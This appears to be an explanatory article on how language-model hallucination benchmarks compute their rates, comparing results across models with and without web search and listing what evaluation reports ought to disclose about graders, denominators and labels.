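Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11%, and its Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. Argon's figure means that it gives a wrong answer 4% of the time when it doesn't have the full answer, not that 4% of all its answers are wrong.

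From the published figures we can work out roughly what happens on 100 questions for two of the leaders.

| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 | 2 |

Fable is the most accurate model on the list and would rank first if errors carried no penalty, but it falls behind once the penalty exceeds about half a point per error. Although its hallucination rate is 69%, about 24% of the answers it attempts are wrong, compared with about 7% for Carbon (counting partly right answers as abstentions).

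With this denominator, a model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it skipped, its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, although it makes no more errors than before.

The hallucination rate can also make models look more different than they are. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Jackson and colleagues describe Haiku as more reliable than models of similar accuracy, and it gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, about 22 per 100 questions compared with 49. But when they attempted an answer, the two models were wrong about equally often (58% of the time for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5, ignoring partly correct answers).

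HalluHard defines its hallucination rate in two ways. For legal, research and medical questions, it is the share of extracted claims that the cited source does not support. For coding, it is the share of answers that contain at least one fabrication. Each conversation has three turns, and GPT-5-mini is the judge. The table gives the rates for two strong models from late 2025, with and without web search.

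| Subject | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The averages mix shares of claims with shares of answers, so the rows for single subjects are more useful. Web search helped most with research and medical questions, but GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose slightly with it on legal questions, as did Opus 4.5's on coding.

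Most of the remaining errors involve real sources. On research questions with web search, 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims cited a source that didn't exist or didn't match its description, while 29.5% cited a source that didn't support them. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. An evaluator who only checks that the citations are genuine would miss most of these errors and might prefer GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that the models often couldn't open the PDFs they found, so they had to write about papers without access to the full text.

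Error rates on the citation tasks also rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, so a test with one question per conversation will probably underestimate errors in longer conversations.

The choice of questions also affects how often models abstain. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones, perhaps because their training data contained just enough about the obscure ones to support a guess. A test with invented drug names may therefore make a model look safer than it is on drugs that doctors seldom prescribe.

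### What an evaluation report should disclose

- What counts as a hallucination, including whether a true claim with a wrong citation or a false claim with a warning counts.
- The numbers of right, wrong and partly right answers and of abstentions, with the denominator of every rate.
- What the model knew and could use, such as a stated confidence threshold, a search tool or a length limit, and how many turns each conversation had.
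- Who or what graded the answers, with the model version, the instructions and the evidence that the grader saw.
- The grader's detection and false alarm rates for each model tested, and the number of expert labels behind them.
- For claim-by-claim checks, how many claims the software extracted, how many it dropped and how many it couldn't verify.
- Where the reference answers came from, when someone last checked them and how many turned out to be wrong.
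- For human labels, how many annotators took part, their qualifications, pay and time per item, the guidelines they followed, and how often they agreed before anyone removed difficult items.
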